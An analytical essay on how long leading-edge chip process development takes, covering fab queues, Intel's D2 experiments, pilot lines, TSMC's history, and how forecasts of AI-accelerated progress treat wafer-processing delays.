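Wafer cost is rarely the main limit for a large chipmaker, though it would matter more to a newcomer. At $20,000 to $30,000 each, 1,023 advanced wafers are worth $20 million to $31 million, roughly what TSMC spends on research and development in a day or a day and a half.

Queues are a bigger problem. By the formula given earlier, raising a single machine's utilisation from 80% to 90% lengthens the average wait from four process times to nine. The fab gets an eighth more trials through the machine, but each lot spends twice as long there on average. If later experiments depend on the results, the extra trials may slow the project down.

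The lab can also fall behind. Suppose engineers run 100 short-loop trials and cut three slices from each. At 48 minutes per slice, one sample-preparation machine needs ten days, longer than the week it took to run the wafers. To keep up, the lab would need several machines, or engineers would have to use a quick measurement to choose which samples to cut.

Splitting lots takes up machine time as well. Rastogi (1999), in *Increasing Experiment Velocity in a Production Environment*, modelled the scanners at D2, an Intel development fab in California. For early development lots, the first wafer took about 30 minutes and each additional one about 3.2. At those rates, 25 wafers with one recipe take 108 minutes, but five groups of five take 215. Modern scanners are much faster but still need some time to change over.

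### Experiments and paperwork at Intel's D2

D2 developed new processes while making Pentium II processors for sale. Making a chip took about eight weeks, and setting up an experiment took two days to a week. Engineers had to repeat the set-up whenever they changed the experiment. Rastogi traced each stage and found that the paperwork spent much of its time waiting for signatures. A committee reviewed experiments only once a week. Many of the signature requirements dated from earlier problems in the fab and mainly served to spread the blame for possible failures.

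Rastogi also simulated the queues at seven scanners, where experiments made up about 10% of the work. The table shows average waits per visit under several rules.

| Rule | Experiments | Production |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Experiments go first | 3.1 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Some layers restricted to certain scanners, first come, first served | 4.5 hours | 2.7 hours |
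| Same restriction, experiments go first | 4.1 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Production lots wait to run in groups of four | 6.1 hours | 33.9 hours |

Without the restriction, giving experimental lots priority cut their wait by 40% and added little to the wait for production lots, because there were so few experiments. With the restriction, priority shortened the wait for experiments much less, and production lots waited twice as long. Rastogi recommended combining the restriction with priority for experiments, even though both kinds of lot waited less without it in these results.

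A wafer visited these scanners about five times, so priority there saved only about ten hours of an eight-week trip. Reducing the paperwork could have saved days. Experiments would gain more from priority at every machine. D2 already gave most experiments some priority over production.

D2 also limited how many experimental wafers could be in the fab at once. Lots on long-term hold didn't count towards the limit, so engineers could put some on hold to make room for others, but bringing the held lots back disrupted the schedule. A fab that keeps wafers in reserve for development has to leave room for them to return.

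These figures are more than 25 years old, and modern fabs have probably replaced much of the paper with software. Where set-up is still slow, an AI system could write the instructions for each group of wafers and check them for conflicts within minutes. The time saved would depend on whether the fab also let the AI system approve the experiments. Some checking is necessary, because a badly planned experiment can shut down a machine that production needs.

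Set-up delays also matter more in short loops. A week of paperwork adds about 6% to a 127-day round but nearly doubles an eight-day one.

### What would several pilot lines add?

More development lines help most when each one can run only a few trials per round. In the search for the shortest clean, going from one wafer per round to five cuts the number of rounds from ten to four, but going from 31 to 155 saves none because the search still takes two rounds.

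When each experiment depends on earlier results, a second line may be more useful for making each round faster than for running twice as many trials at the old speed. If a single machine is busy 90% of the time, splitting its lots evenly between two lines lowers utilisation to 45% on each, and the average wait falls from nine process times to about 0.8.

A full second line needs at least one machine of each type, and a company without a spare EUV scanner might have to wait until 2028 or 2029 to get one. Equipment makers can take over some of the work sooner. Lam Research's *Lam’s Oregon Lab Expansion Launches to Accelerate AI Chip Innovation* announces another lab with more cleanroom space, where Lam plans to help customers develop processes. These labs are probably most useful for short loops, since a chipmaker still needs its own full flow to see how all the steps work together.

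Differences between machines can make trials on separate production lines misleading. Suppose a new recipe makes printed features 0.3 nanometres narrower, but line A prints everything 0.5 nanometres wider than line B. If engineers run the new recipe only on A and the old one only on B, the new recipe appears to make features 0.2 nanometres wider. They can avoid this by splitting a lot of wafers on each line between the two recipes and comparing wafers within each line. This takes no extra wafers, but each line can test fewer recipes at once.

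Machines also change over time. Rastogi notes that a scanner drifts and has to be requalified if it hasn't run a process for about a week. University fabs use the same machines for many kinds of chips, and USC Viterbi's *How an innovative California DREAMS collaboration uses big data to reduce failures* (2024) reports that these fabs have long struggled with process variability and unreliable equipment. A pilot line that constantly switches between experiments could have similar trouble, so engineers need to keep running standard wafers to measure the drift.

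Intel kept its fabs closely matched with a policy called Copy Exactly, under which all the fabs running a process had to approve any change to it. Matched fabs make it easier to compare results, but the approvals slow down improvements. Pilot lines don't have to match this closely if each one runs its own comparison. Sometimes a new recipe works on one line but not another, which is useful to learn early because the recipe will eventually have to work on many machines in a volume fab.

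## How much faster could a whole new node be developed?

If decisions took no time and measurements took two days, developing a node would probably be only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. Making it three to six times as fast would also require quicker and fewer trips through the fab. Money can buy much of the reduction in trip time, but the number of trips depends on how many problems engineers or an AI system can foresee.

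### One timetable

A simple formula combines the steps:

T = N × (w + m + d) + q

Here *T* is the development time in days, and *N* is the number of full-flow rounds that must run one after another. Each round takes *w* days to process the wafers, *m* to measure and diagnose them, and *d* to decide on the next change and prepare it. The final reliability qualification takes *q* days. The formula leaves out short loops and parallel lots because they can mostly run while a full-flow lot is in the fab.

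If developing a node took ten rounds, each with 90 days of processing, 14 of measurement and 14 of deciding, followed by a single 42-day qualification, it would take 1,222 days, or about three years and four months. The inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration, not any company's data.

The evidence on wafer times and failure analysis suggests slightly different inputs for a leading-edge process: 120 days for an ordinary lot, about a week to measure and diagnose, and about a week to decide and set up. Ten rounds plus qualification take 1,382 days, close to the four years TSMC spent bringing N2 from full development to volume production. Each row of the table adds a change to those above it.

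| Change | Illustrative case | Speedup | Leading-edge case | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,222 days | 1 | 1,382 days | 1 |
| Instant decisions, two-day measurement | 962 days | 1.3 | 1,262 days | 1.1 |
| Faster wafers (30 days and 40 days) | 362 days | 3.4 | 462 days | 3.0 |
| Five rounds instead of ten | 202 days | 6.0 | 252 days | 5.5 |

The first change achieves little because the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits the total gain, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. In the illustrative case, processing and qualification take 942 of the 1,222 days, so development would be only 1.3 times as fast even if everything else took no time. Instant decisions alone would make it 1.13 times as fast.

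The same thing happens within individual steps. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (2026) reports speedups of up to 57 times in correcting mask patterns, and warns that speeding up each part exposes a new bottleneck. If correction took a third of the time needed to prepare a mask, making it 57 times as fast would make mask preparation only about 1.5 times as fast.

Mask-making also limits how short *d* can get. A survey in Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* put the expected time to make and ship one mask at about 9.5 days for 10- and 7-nanometre processes. *ZettaLith* (2025) gives two to three months as the time to prepare a full leading-edge mask set. Instant decisions would therefore save the full 14 days only in rounds that reuse old masks or don't need new ones until late in the flow.

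Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, does a similar calculation for taking a chip from design to qualified device, using invented inputs to show how the arithmetic works. In the most optimistic scenario, design becomes eight times as fast and verification four times, but the whole project becomes only twice as fast. Fabrication and assembly barely speed up, so their share of the time rises from 20% to 36%. Process development should gain even less from faster thinking, because processing wafers takes up much more of the time.

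### Fewer rounds or faster thinking?

Halving the number of rounds would by itself cut the illustrative programme to 632 days, making it 1.9 times as fast. Avoiding just over two of the ten rounds would save as much time as instant decisions and two-day measurement combined. Wang similarly suggests that in chip design, avoiding a repeat manufacturing run may save more time than speeding up any single task.

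The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022) shows how much one correct choice can matter. Chiang became TSMC's head of research and development in 1997. At the 180-nanometre generation, his team adopted a new insulator that the fab spun onto the wafer as a liquid. The insulator passed the reliability tests in development but caused failures in volume production, so the team worked through the holidays to put the old material back.

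For the 130-nanometre generation, IBM and its partners chose another spun-on insulator. Chiang refused to use one again and chose a material deposited from vapour. IBM's choice ran into reliability problems, and by Chiang's account TSMC became the first company to ship production wafers combining copper wiring with the new type of insulator. TSMC had no experience with copper, which IBM had worked on for more than ten years. Chiang says TSMC was "very, very lucky", and one bad experience was weak evidence for rejecting a whole class of materials. But his choice avoided a problem that faster analysis would have found only after the wafers had been processed.

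Simulation could help companies make more such choices. SK hynix, a Korean memory maker, is developing AI models of etching partly to make fewer real wafers, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI*. One of its team leaders said that new machines and materials arrive every year, which leaves too little time to make the models accurate. The company also sped up its simulations of heat and mechanical deformation in chips more than 30-fold. If such simulations took five of the 14 days spent deciding in each illustrative round, that speedup would shorten the programme by only about 4%, less than half of what avoiding a single round would save.

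The six-fold gain in the table assumes that nothing has to be done in place of the five avoided rounds. If engineers had to replace each round with three consecutive short loops of eight days each, that would add 120 days, for a total of 322, and the gain would fall to 3.8-fold.

### How do the inputs change the answer?

The next table keeps decisions instant and measurement at two days, and varies the number of rounds and the wafer time.

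| Wafer time | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 652 days | 1,262 days | 1,872 days |
| 90 days | 502 days | 962 days | 1,422 days |
| 40 days | 252 days | 462 days | 672 days |
| 15 days | 127 days | 212 days | 297 days |

A fast fab can make up for poor guesses that lead to more rounds of experiments. Fifteen rounds at 15 days take less time than five rounds at 90 days. Spending less time measuring and deciding also helps more in a fast fab. Over ten rounds, cutting that time from 28 days to two per round makes development 1.2 times as fast if wafers take 120 days, but 2.2 times as fast if they take 15. An AI system that contributes little at today's wafer speeds could therefore become much more valuable if a company like Rapidus meets its targets.

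The biggest uncertainty is that nobody outside TSMC knows *N* or *w* for N2. If TSMC used hot lots for its most important experiments, it has already had the three-fold gain from faster wafers. Going much faster would then take fewer rounds or a different kind of fab. On the other hand, Semiconductor Engineering notes that cycle times fall as a process matures, so some early rounds may have taken more than 120 days.

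### Paying for idle machines

Wafers get through a conventional fab in 30 or 40 days only if they hardly ever wait. That requires keeping some machines idle, which is difficult to pay for. Even in an efficiently sized fab, depreciation is about 55% of the cost, according to Chiang.

Hand-carrying two lots in each of ten rounds would save 800 days in the leading-edge case and cost $40 million to $60 million in lost sales, by the earlier estimate. But two lots are only 50 wafers per round, too few for all the teams working on a new node. To run more wafers this fast, the company would need a development line with spare capacity.

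Such a line wouldn't need spare machines of every type. Chiang describes a line of 300 machines on which the slowest handles three wafers an hour and another handles 300. The fast machine is idle about 90% of the time, while adding a second slow machine doubles the whole line's capacity. Lowering a machine type's utilisation from 90% to 50% at the same output takes 80% more machines.

A chipmaker may find this worthwhile even if it loses money on each wafer. Negele's *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* similarly concludes that companies could probably take less time to bring a new chip design into mass production on an existing process if they spent more than is now economical.

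### Have crash programmes worked?

The best historical example of shorter rounds comes from Chiang. In the early 2000s, executives at other chip companies asked him how TSMC could develop a generation in 12 to 18 months when they needed two years. He replied that a generation took about six learning cycles, plus short loops, and that TSMC's development engineers worked three shifts while theirs worked one. He told them TSMC would still win even if they were twice as smart.

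Six cycles in 12 to 18 months is 61 to 91 days per cycle, compared with about 122 for a company that took two years. TSMC was 1.3 to 2 times as fast overall, although in theory its wafers moved 24 hours a day instead of eight. Chiang admits that night shifts were less effective and that "three to one" was an exaggeration. Processes were also much simpler then, so six cycles may be too few for a node like N2.

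TSMC tried round-the-clock development again for its 10-nanometre process. *TSMC Accelerates 10nm Process Project With Ambitious Goal* (Liu, 2014) describes the "Night Hawk Program", in which more than 400 specialists worked in three shifts for 30% more base salary and 50% larger bonuses. TSMC aimed to start production in 2016 and did so around the end of that year. This was a good result, especially compared with Intel's 10-nanometre process, but TSMC had also chosen a smaller increase in density, so the extra shifts may explain only part of its speed.

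TSMC's later task force for N2 had less visible results. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Forms Task Force to Accelerate 2nm Chip Production* gave early 2026 as the expected date for N2, and volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2025. The task force may have saved a few months or prevented a delay, but it didn't make N2's development several times as fast.

TSMC's current plans don't show a large speedup either. It was setting up a baseline process for N2 in 2022 and began volume production about three years later. It was doing the same for A14 in 2024 and plans to begin volume production in 2028. The company uses such phrases loosely, so the comparison is rough, but development seems to be taking at least as long as before.

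The interval between nodes can shrink even when each node takes longer to develop. Hutcheson (2013), in *From the Front Lines*, found that TSMC had cut the interval from 12 quarters at 130 nanometres to eight at 28, while development before the production ramp had lengthened since the 65- and 40-nanometre generations. TSMC made up for the longer development by starting it earlier and increasing output faster.

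Rapidus is the closest current test of how much fast wafer processing could speed up node development. If each round took 50 days to process the wafers and two weeks to measure them and decide what to do next, Rapidus would have time for about 13 consecutive rounds between its first lot in June 2025 and volume production at the end of 2027.

### What the formula omits

The formula assumes that the machines and materials already exist. If a process needs a new class of machine, its engineers could wait five or six years for it, however quickly they learn. New materials can also fail after passing qualification, as Chiang's insulator did. Such a failure adds at least one more round and another reliability test, or 160 days in the illustrative case.

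After development, engineers have to transfer the process to a volume fab and increase output. Futurum says that an advanced process now takes about a year to reach commercial yield after a chip design is finished, compared with three to six months for a mature one. Rapidus hopes to return to three to six months. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* suggests that TSMC may also learn faster by starting several fabs at once and sharing their data.

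Bringing a fab to full output takes time even if yields are good. Rapidus plans to go from 6,000 wafers a month to about 25,000 within its first year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets 2nm mass production in 2027*. If output rises steadily, the fab will make about 186,000 wafers that year, compared with 300,000 at the full rate. The difference is about four and a half months of full output.

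If transfer and ramp-up together add a year that AI can't shorten, the illustrative programme would take 1,587 days to reach full output and the fastest version would take 567. The fastest version would then be 2.8 times as fast overall, compared with six times as fast for development alone. A large fab takes at least about 20 months from design to first wafers, so if work on a new fab and a 202-day development programme started on the same day, the process would be ready more than a year before the fab.

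### Which delays are physical?

Most steps combine physical limits with choices and missing knowledge.

| Step | Fixed by physics | Fixed by current practice or cost | Limited by knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing wafers | Film growth, heating, etching | Large lots, batch machines | Recipes that need fewer steps |
| Waiting between machines | Almost nothing | High utilisation, staffing | When machines will fail |
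| Making masks | Writing with electron beams | Number of mask writers | How to correct the pattern |
| Measuring and diagnosing | Cutting samples, collecting enough electrons | Queues in the lab | Where to look |
| Deciding and preparing | Almost nothing | Approvals, working hours | Cause of the fault, best next change |
| Repeating rounds | At least one full trip to confirm the process | Wafers per round, yield the company will accept | Hidden and unexpected faults |
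| Qualifying reliability | Time for wear to occur | Standard test lengths, safety margins | How far to trust a harsher test |
| Obtaining machines | Polishing mirrors, letting them cool | Order queues, repeated testing | Design of a new class of machine |
| Building a fab | A month or two of curing and cleaning | Permits, labour, shifts | Layout for an unfinished process |
| Ramping up output | One trip through the fab | Number of installed machines | Faults that appear only in volume |

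Physics accounts for little of the time that the development steps take. Ten rounds with a week of processing and a day of lab work each, plus 42 days of qualification, would take 122 days, a tenth of the illustrative total. But no leading-edge fab is known to have come close to processing wafers in a week. With conventional machines and no queues, the same ten rounds would take between 292 and 452 days.

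If someone could also foresee every fault, one eight-day round would be enough to confirm the process. The lifetime test would then take five times as long as everything before it.

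## What do forecasts of AI-driven chip progress assume about these delays?

Optimistic forecasters mostly accept that chip technology takes months or years to improve, but they expect AI to shorten these delays once it takes over the research. A much more pessimistic Samsung engineer expects AI to add only a few percentage points a year to the growth of chip output. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the engineer is predicting how many more chips will be made over two or three years, and the optimists are predicting how much better chips will get over many years. The most aggressive current forecasts, in which AI overtakes the best human AI researchers in 2027, barely depend on new chip technology.

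### Three loops with different delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, makes the most detailed optimistic case. Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper describes three loops through which AI could help to create better AI:

| Loop | Work AI would take over | Delay | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Room to grow |
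|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | Months to train a new model | 50% | A trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | All research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to bring it into fabs, then "many months" to make chips | 65% | A million-fold |
| Chip production | All labour for building and running fabs, using robots | Years to build fabs | 80% | 100,000-fold |

"Acceleration" means that each jump in ability, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the last. The last column gives estimates of how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) could grow before reaching physical limits. The production figure assumes energy collected on Earth. Forethought calls all these numbers very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

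The delay for chip technology covers bringing a finished improvement into a fab, but not the rounds of trials needed to develop it. Those rounds took about four years for N2. In the forum comments under *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a reader objected that ASML's improvements must take longer than months, and one of the authors agreed. The author also accepted the reader's point that the million-fold figure counts only energy efficiency, whereas the cost of making chips is the tighter limit today, so cheaper manufacturing might add further gains.

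The paper's appendix separates fast and slow parts of chip technology. A fab can often start making a new Nvidia design without delay, but ASML has to build and install an improved scanner before a fab can use it. Forethought argues that the slow parts need not set the pace, because faster loops will produce smarter AI that finds ways to shorten the slower ones, and because the slowest parts often contribute little to overall progress. The second reason may hold for basic materials science, but it doesn't apply to ASML's research, which the appendix lists among the larger drivers of progress.

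### Where does the 65% come from?

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains that the estimate depends on *r*, the number of times output doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If *r* is 1, each doubling of research takes as long as the last. If *r* is 2, doubling the research quadruples the output, so the next doubling takes half as long.

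For computer hardware, *r* has historically been about 5, meaning that each doubling of total research came with a 32-fold increase in computing power per dollar. Forethought reduces this to 3 by assuming that human thinking makes up 60% of the research inputs. It then roughly doubles *r*, to about 6, because better chips let companies train smarter models as well as run more of them. Finally, it lowers *r* to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and somewhat further because many experts think current chips are approaching their limits. The result is still well above 1.

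The historical figure combines the effects of thinking and physical experiments. Chip companies hired more engineers and ran more test wafers over the same decades, so the data can't show what happens when only the thinking increases. The figure also combines gains from new manufacturing processes with gains from better chip designs, so it is weak evidence of how fast anyone could develop a node.

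Multiplying *r* by 0.6 amounts to assuming a particular formula:

research per year = thinking^0.6 × experiments^0.4

With this formula, doubling the thinking always adds 52% to the research, even if the number of experiments never changes. A stricter assumption is that experiments take up a fixed 40% of the time, however good the thinking is. The difference is large:

| Increase in thinking | Research speedup by the formula | Speedup if 40% of the time is fixed |
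|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 times | 16 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 times | 63 | 2.5 |

Chip processes probably fall somewhere in between, since better thinking can replace some wafer runs but not all. The fixed share of the time is also likely well above 40%, given that deciding took only 11% in the earlier ten-round timetable.

Even if *r* is well above 1, the time it takes to process wafers would eventually limit progress. With an *r* of 3, each doubling of total research takes a quarter as long as the one before. If the first took four years, the next three would take one year, then three months, then about three weeks. The three-month doubling would already be shorter than the 120 days a wafer ordinarily spends in the fab. Progress in chip technology would then have to slow down unless fabs had become much faster. Forethought considers the possibility of AI progress doubling every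 day, but says this is harder to judge for chip technology because chips take time to make.

### A fab engineer's estimate

The pessimistic estimate comes from *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a post by an engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States. The engineer assumes AI does all desk work at ten times human speed, and predicts that leading-edge capacity would then grow by 16.8% to 18.2% a year instead of 14%. Growth for the whole chip industry would rise from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%.

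Both predictions come from raising the growth rate by 20% to 30%, a figure the engineer calls "ultimately a guess". The engineer is more confident, at 70% to 80%, about the bottlenecks behind it, which are the supply of EUV scanners, the need to run real wafers, slow physical processes, and construction. Better planning might shorten construction by three to six months. Over three years, the extra growth would leave leading-edge output only 8% to 11% higher than it would otherwise be.

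These figures concern output and provide almost no information about process development. The 14% baseline may also be too low. If about 300 EUV scanners were in use at the end of 2025 (a rough guess), ASML's planned deliveries would raise the number by 22% to 24% a year until 2028. Wafer output may grow at a different rate, because newer processes use more EUV layers and newer scanners are faster. Still, ordinary investment alone might increase output by more than the engineer expects from investment and AI together. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML raise production from 65 scanners a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML might make about 110 in 2028, well short of that level.

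People also disagree about labour. The engineer thinks technicians are easy to train, since entry-level courses take only 8 to 10 weeks. But in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt expect shortages of skilled people to keep the world's total AI computing below 10³⁶ operations by 2034. If they are right, AI that trained or replaced those people could increase output by more than the engineer predicts.

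The engineer expects little from humanoid robots because machines already move wafers around modern fabs. That is a good argument about running fabs, but Forethought's third loop also has robots building the fabs and the machines that go in them. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that robots building more robots could double their number in about a year with current physical technology and plentiful AI labour. That figure does not apply directly to chips, because the fastest well-documented fabs took about 20 months to build and Zeiss would still need years to expand its mirror production.

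### What do Amodei and the AI Futures Project assume?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more general version of the engineer's argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks how much extra intelligence helps when something else is scarce, and his first example is the speed of the outside world. He argues that experiments on cells can't go faster than the cells do, that hardware has a similar limit, and that many experiments have to be done in sequence.

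Amodei still expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. He predicts that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a speedup of about ten times in a field full of slow experiments. Chip processes might speed up less, since a tenfold speedup would exceed even the fastest case in the earlier timetable.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a much shorter timeline. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. The Samsung engineer imagines roughly this kind of AI, so the engineer's prediction might become testable soon.

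AI Futures Project's main evidence for its forecasts is an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. For one of the forecasts, AI Futures Project keeps its existing model and selects the simulated futures that match this acceleration. The December 2025 version of that model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), allows for limits on chip production to slow the growth of computing power, but leaves out any speedup of hardware research or production by AI.

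Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a year might be enough for AI-driven hardware progress to make a substantial difference, so he adjusted the model's results by hand. He put the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years at 60%, up from the model's 43%, partly because of hardware and wider economic automation. He raised the chance of doing so within one year only from 26% to 30%.

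A year allows about three ordinary rounds of process development, or eight with hot lots. That could improve the yield of an existing process but would rarely produce a new one. In 2027, chipmakers will mostly use machines they already own or have on order. Leaving out AI-driven hardware research therefore hardly changes a forecast for that year, but it matters more for forecasts that extend to 2030.

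### Where do the forecasts part?

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests comparing such views by asking how much progress fields such as hardware, batteries and materials would make in a calendar year if AI took over all their intellectual work. Progress is measured in years at the old human pace. For chip processes, the earlier timetable gives between 1.1 and about six years of progress per calendar year, depending on what else changes.

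The number of rounds accounts for much of that range. The engineer is almost certainly right that fabs would need real wafers even if AI analysed every result perfectly, but doesn't estimate how many rounds would remain. Forethought's formula implies that more thinking will keep reducing the need for experiments. Chipmakers could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many consecutive full-flow rounds their recent nodes took.

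Simulation affects how many of those rounds engineers can skip. By the engineer's standard, AI would have to predict yield accurately without running wafers, which may never happen. But a less accurate simulation could still save rounds if it ranked the options correctly.

The forecasts also differ in how much idle capacity they assume someone would buy, although neither side discusses it in these terms. The engineer says fabs need as much uptime as possible because an EUV scanner costs about $300 million, and treats a wafer run lasting months as something AI can't shorten. But wafers spend most of those months in queues, which a company could avoid by paying for idle capacity if it valued a better process highly enough. AI might make that expense worthwhile even without making any machine faster.

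People who agree about everything else could still disagree about how much new processes matter, because they assume different time horizons. Five years is enough time for about 14 ordinary rounds, or 39 with hot lots, which is enough for a complete node. It is also enough time to build a fab and wait for scanners. A forecast can reasonably ignore new processes if it expects the decisive period to last one year, but not if it expects ten.

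### Could AI progress quickly on existing chips?

AI progress can be fast even if process development is slow, because better algorithms make existing chips more useful. Forethought attributes recent growth in effective compute to a 4.2-fold annual increase in computing power and a threefold annual improvement in algorithms. If computing power stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at that rate, the same chips would be 27 times as effective after three years.

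But algorithms might not keep improving at that rate, because researchers need chips to test them. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If so, a limited chip supply would slow software research too. Some algorithms also help only in large training runs, so their benefits depend on computing power continuing to grow. Davidson (2026) accepts this objection in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but thinks the effect is small, based on a guess about how AI companies measure their progress. He asks the companies to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

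Companies can also make much faster chips without a new manufacturing process by improving their designs. In 2023 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, estimated that the company's chips had become 1,000 times as fast at running AI models in ten years, and attributed only a factor of 2.5 to better manufacturing processes. He attributed a factor of 16 to simpler number formats, a gain that companies can't repeat indefinitely.

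Even if AI produced a new chip design in a day, making the masks, processing the wafers and packaging the chips would still take roughly five to eight months.

New chip processes would matter most if software progress ran out early. In one of Forethought's scenarios, AI software quickly improves by a factor of about 1,000, and then its progress slows. Further AI progress has to come from better chips and more of them, so it starts slowly.

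### Could one project outpace everyone else's chip supply?

A single AI project would find it hard to get far ahead by making more chips. If its supply grew by 18.2% a year, the top of the engineer's range, while everyone else's grew by 14%, its supply would take about 19 years to double relative to theirs. Building its own fab could eventually put it further ahead, but the project would need a manufacturing process, experienced staff and scanners from ASML, which reportedly has none left to sell before 2029.

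The suppliers also serve the project's rivals. If the project's AI helped ASML or TSMC improve a machine or process, other customers would probably benefit too, unless the project negotiated exclusive rights. Forethought similarly expects progress that depends on chip technology to spread power among more companies and countries, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, than progress in software alone would.

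An AI project could get more chips much faster by outbidding rivals for existing output. If its share of the world's new AI chips rose from 10% to 30%, everyone else's would fall from 90% to 70%, so its supply relative to theirs would nearly quadruple without any new machines. But chipmakers have good reasons not to depend on one customer, and governments would probably notice the shift.

A lead in software could grow much faster than a lead in chips, but it is also easier to steal. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that replaces human AI researchers, and perhaps the model itself, if a company trained one soon. China would still need enough chips to run the AI.
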